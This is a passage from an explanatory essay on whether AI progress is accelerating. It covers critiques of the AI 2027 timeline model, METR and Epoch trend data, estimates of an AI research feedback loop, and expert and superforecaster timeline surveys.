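Under the super-exponential assumption, starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the forecast by only ten months. The blogger titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the starting ability hardly affects the forecast, the result depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also ran the curve backwards, found that it didn't fit METR's earlier measurements, and argued that the case for the 10% figure was weak.

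These objections seem right, although the argument about infinite horizons has some force. An AI that can do tasks of every length must at some point have had a horizon that grew faster than exponentially. That doesn't mean the faster growth has begun, or that it is spread evenly over all the doublings. In METR's formula, b could stay the same for years and then fall towards zero quite suddenly. A system that fails 40% of its tasks can also have an infinite horizon, so an infinite horizon wouldn't by itself make a system a superhuman coder.

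Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland replied to the critique in 2025, accepting some corrections but still thinking super-exponential growth plausible. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the model. The new version ties the time horizon to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) rather than the date. By default, each doubling of the horizon still takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, but users can change that setting. The new forecast for fully automated coding was a few years later than the old one, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

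Tying the horizon to effective compute makes the assumption less drastic. The horizon becomes infinite at a certain level of effective compute, and the date depends on how quickly companies reach that level. Slower investment would delay the date, which could not happen in a model based only on time. The size of the shrinkage is still largely a judgement.

### What the measurements show

METR's doubling times have become shorter. Tadepalli reports 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024. These figures are weak evidence of continuing acceleration because the periods overlap and each shorter period includes fewer AI systems. Later estimates are also longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, about 128 days, for METR's horizon at 80%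 success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months. A single speed-up, from doubling every six or seven months to doubling every three or four, would explain all of these figures.

METR's chart can't show whether the pace has changed again. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The series that Nguyen and Fithian analysed ends with that system, in May 2026. Starting from 16 hours in April, a four-month doubling time would have brought the horizon to about 54 hours by November, and an 89-day doubling time would have brought it to about 84 hours. METR's tasks are too short to distinguish between these two horizons.

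Epoch's index covers a longer period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to the start of September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The estimate did not rise with the extra months of data, as it should have if progress had kept accelerating, so the index also suggests a single step up in the rate of progress, at about the time the first reasoning models appeared.

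Comparing individual systems, however, suggests that progress is still accelerating. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate was about 11 points a year over the first interval and about 16 over the second. Three systems are too few to outweigh a trend fitted to many more, but if the score also rose by well over 14 points in the next year, a single step would no longer describe the data well.

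The laboratories publish more dramatic numbers about their own research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work under only broad human oversight by August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started at 1% or less. Li and colleagues note that by mid-August OpenAI was running 3.1 days of AI work for every day of human work.

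All these figures rose very fast, but they measure how much AI contributes to research, not how fast AI improves as a result. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI and progress no faster, if the AI did the easiest quarter or if human review took up the time saved. A share also has to stop growing at 100%, so a steep early rise is normal. But the lack of a new bend in Epoch's index is also only weak evidence against an acceleration, because improvements from the summer's research may take months to reach a released model.

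Anthropic has also tested how good AI's research decisions are. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This result is more relevant to the loop because it bears on research taste.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. They break it into three steps and multiply the strengths together:

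strength = (software progress per unit of research effort) × (research effort gained per point on Epoch's index) × (points gained per unit of software progress)

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three steps' values is above 1. The first step has a value of 1, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The third has a value of 6.5, based on the past relationship between computing power and the index. The product is then above 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

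One estimate of the actual productivity gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from the start of that period found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

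With these numbers, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.56%, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If the strength stayed at 0.56, software would eventually improve 2.3 times as fast as without the feedback, and then hold that pace. A loop below the threshold therefore produces the single step up that METR's and Epoch's data seem to show, although reasoning models and higher spending could explain the step just as well.

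The 9% is probably too high. The engineers seem to have overestimated their gains, and human labour is only one part of research effort. Technical workers in a METR survey reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be a gain of only 2 to 4% per point.

The threshold is uncertain as well. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining at 9%, though not at 4%. The conclusion that the loop is too weak today is reasonable, but it depends on a survey and on a growth rate that nobody outside the companies can check.

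An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, each of those four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys experts and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their latest answers. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, combines predictions from anyone who takes part. Its dates here are from July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778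 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024).

| Source | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | one system passes several tests, including a Turing test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
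| AI Impacts | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The institute's dates apply only if the event happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Wording also matters a great deal, because the researchers' answers to the two AI Impacts questions were 69 years apart. One question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply, and the other was about machines being able to do every job, two outcomes that are hard to distinguish.

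None of these dates is a forecast of acceleration, because AI could reach any of the milestones at a steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues report that in a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. AI Impacts asked whether technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at every task. In each of its surveys since 2016, a majority of respondents thought the chance was about even or better.

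In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. He has a stake in the outcome, and his forecast is about automation, which leads to lasting acceleration only if r is above 1.

These forecasters' track record is mixed. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. In AI Impacts' surveys, respondents' forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022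 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, overestimated the pace of progress, whereas the surveys have mostly underestimated it. When the AI Futures Project reviewed the scenario's 2025 predictions, it found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. These results all concern benchmarks and products over a year or two. Nobody yet has a track record of forecasting whether AI progress will speed itself up, and the METR question won't be settled until 2029.
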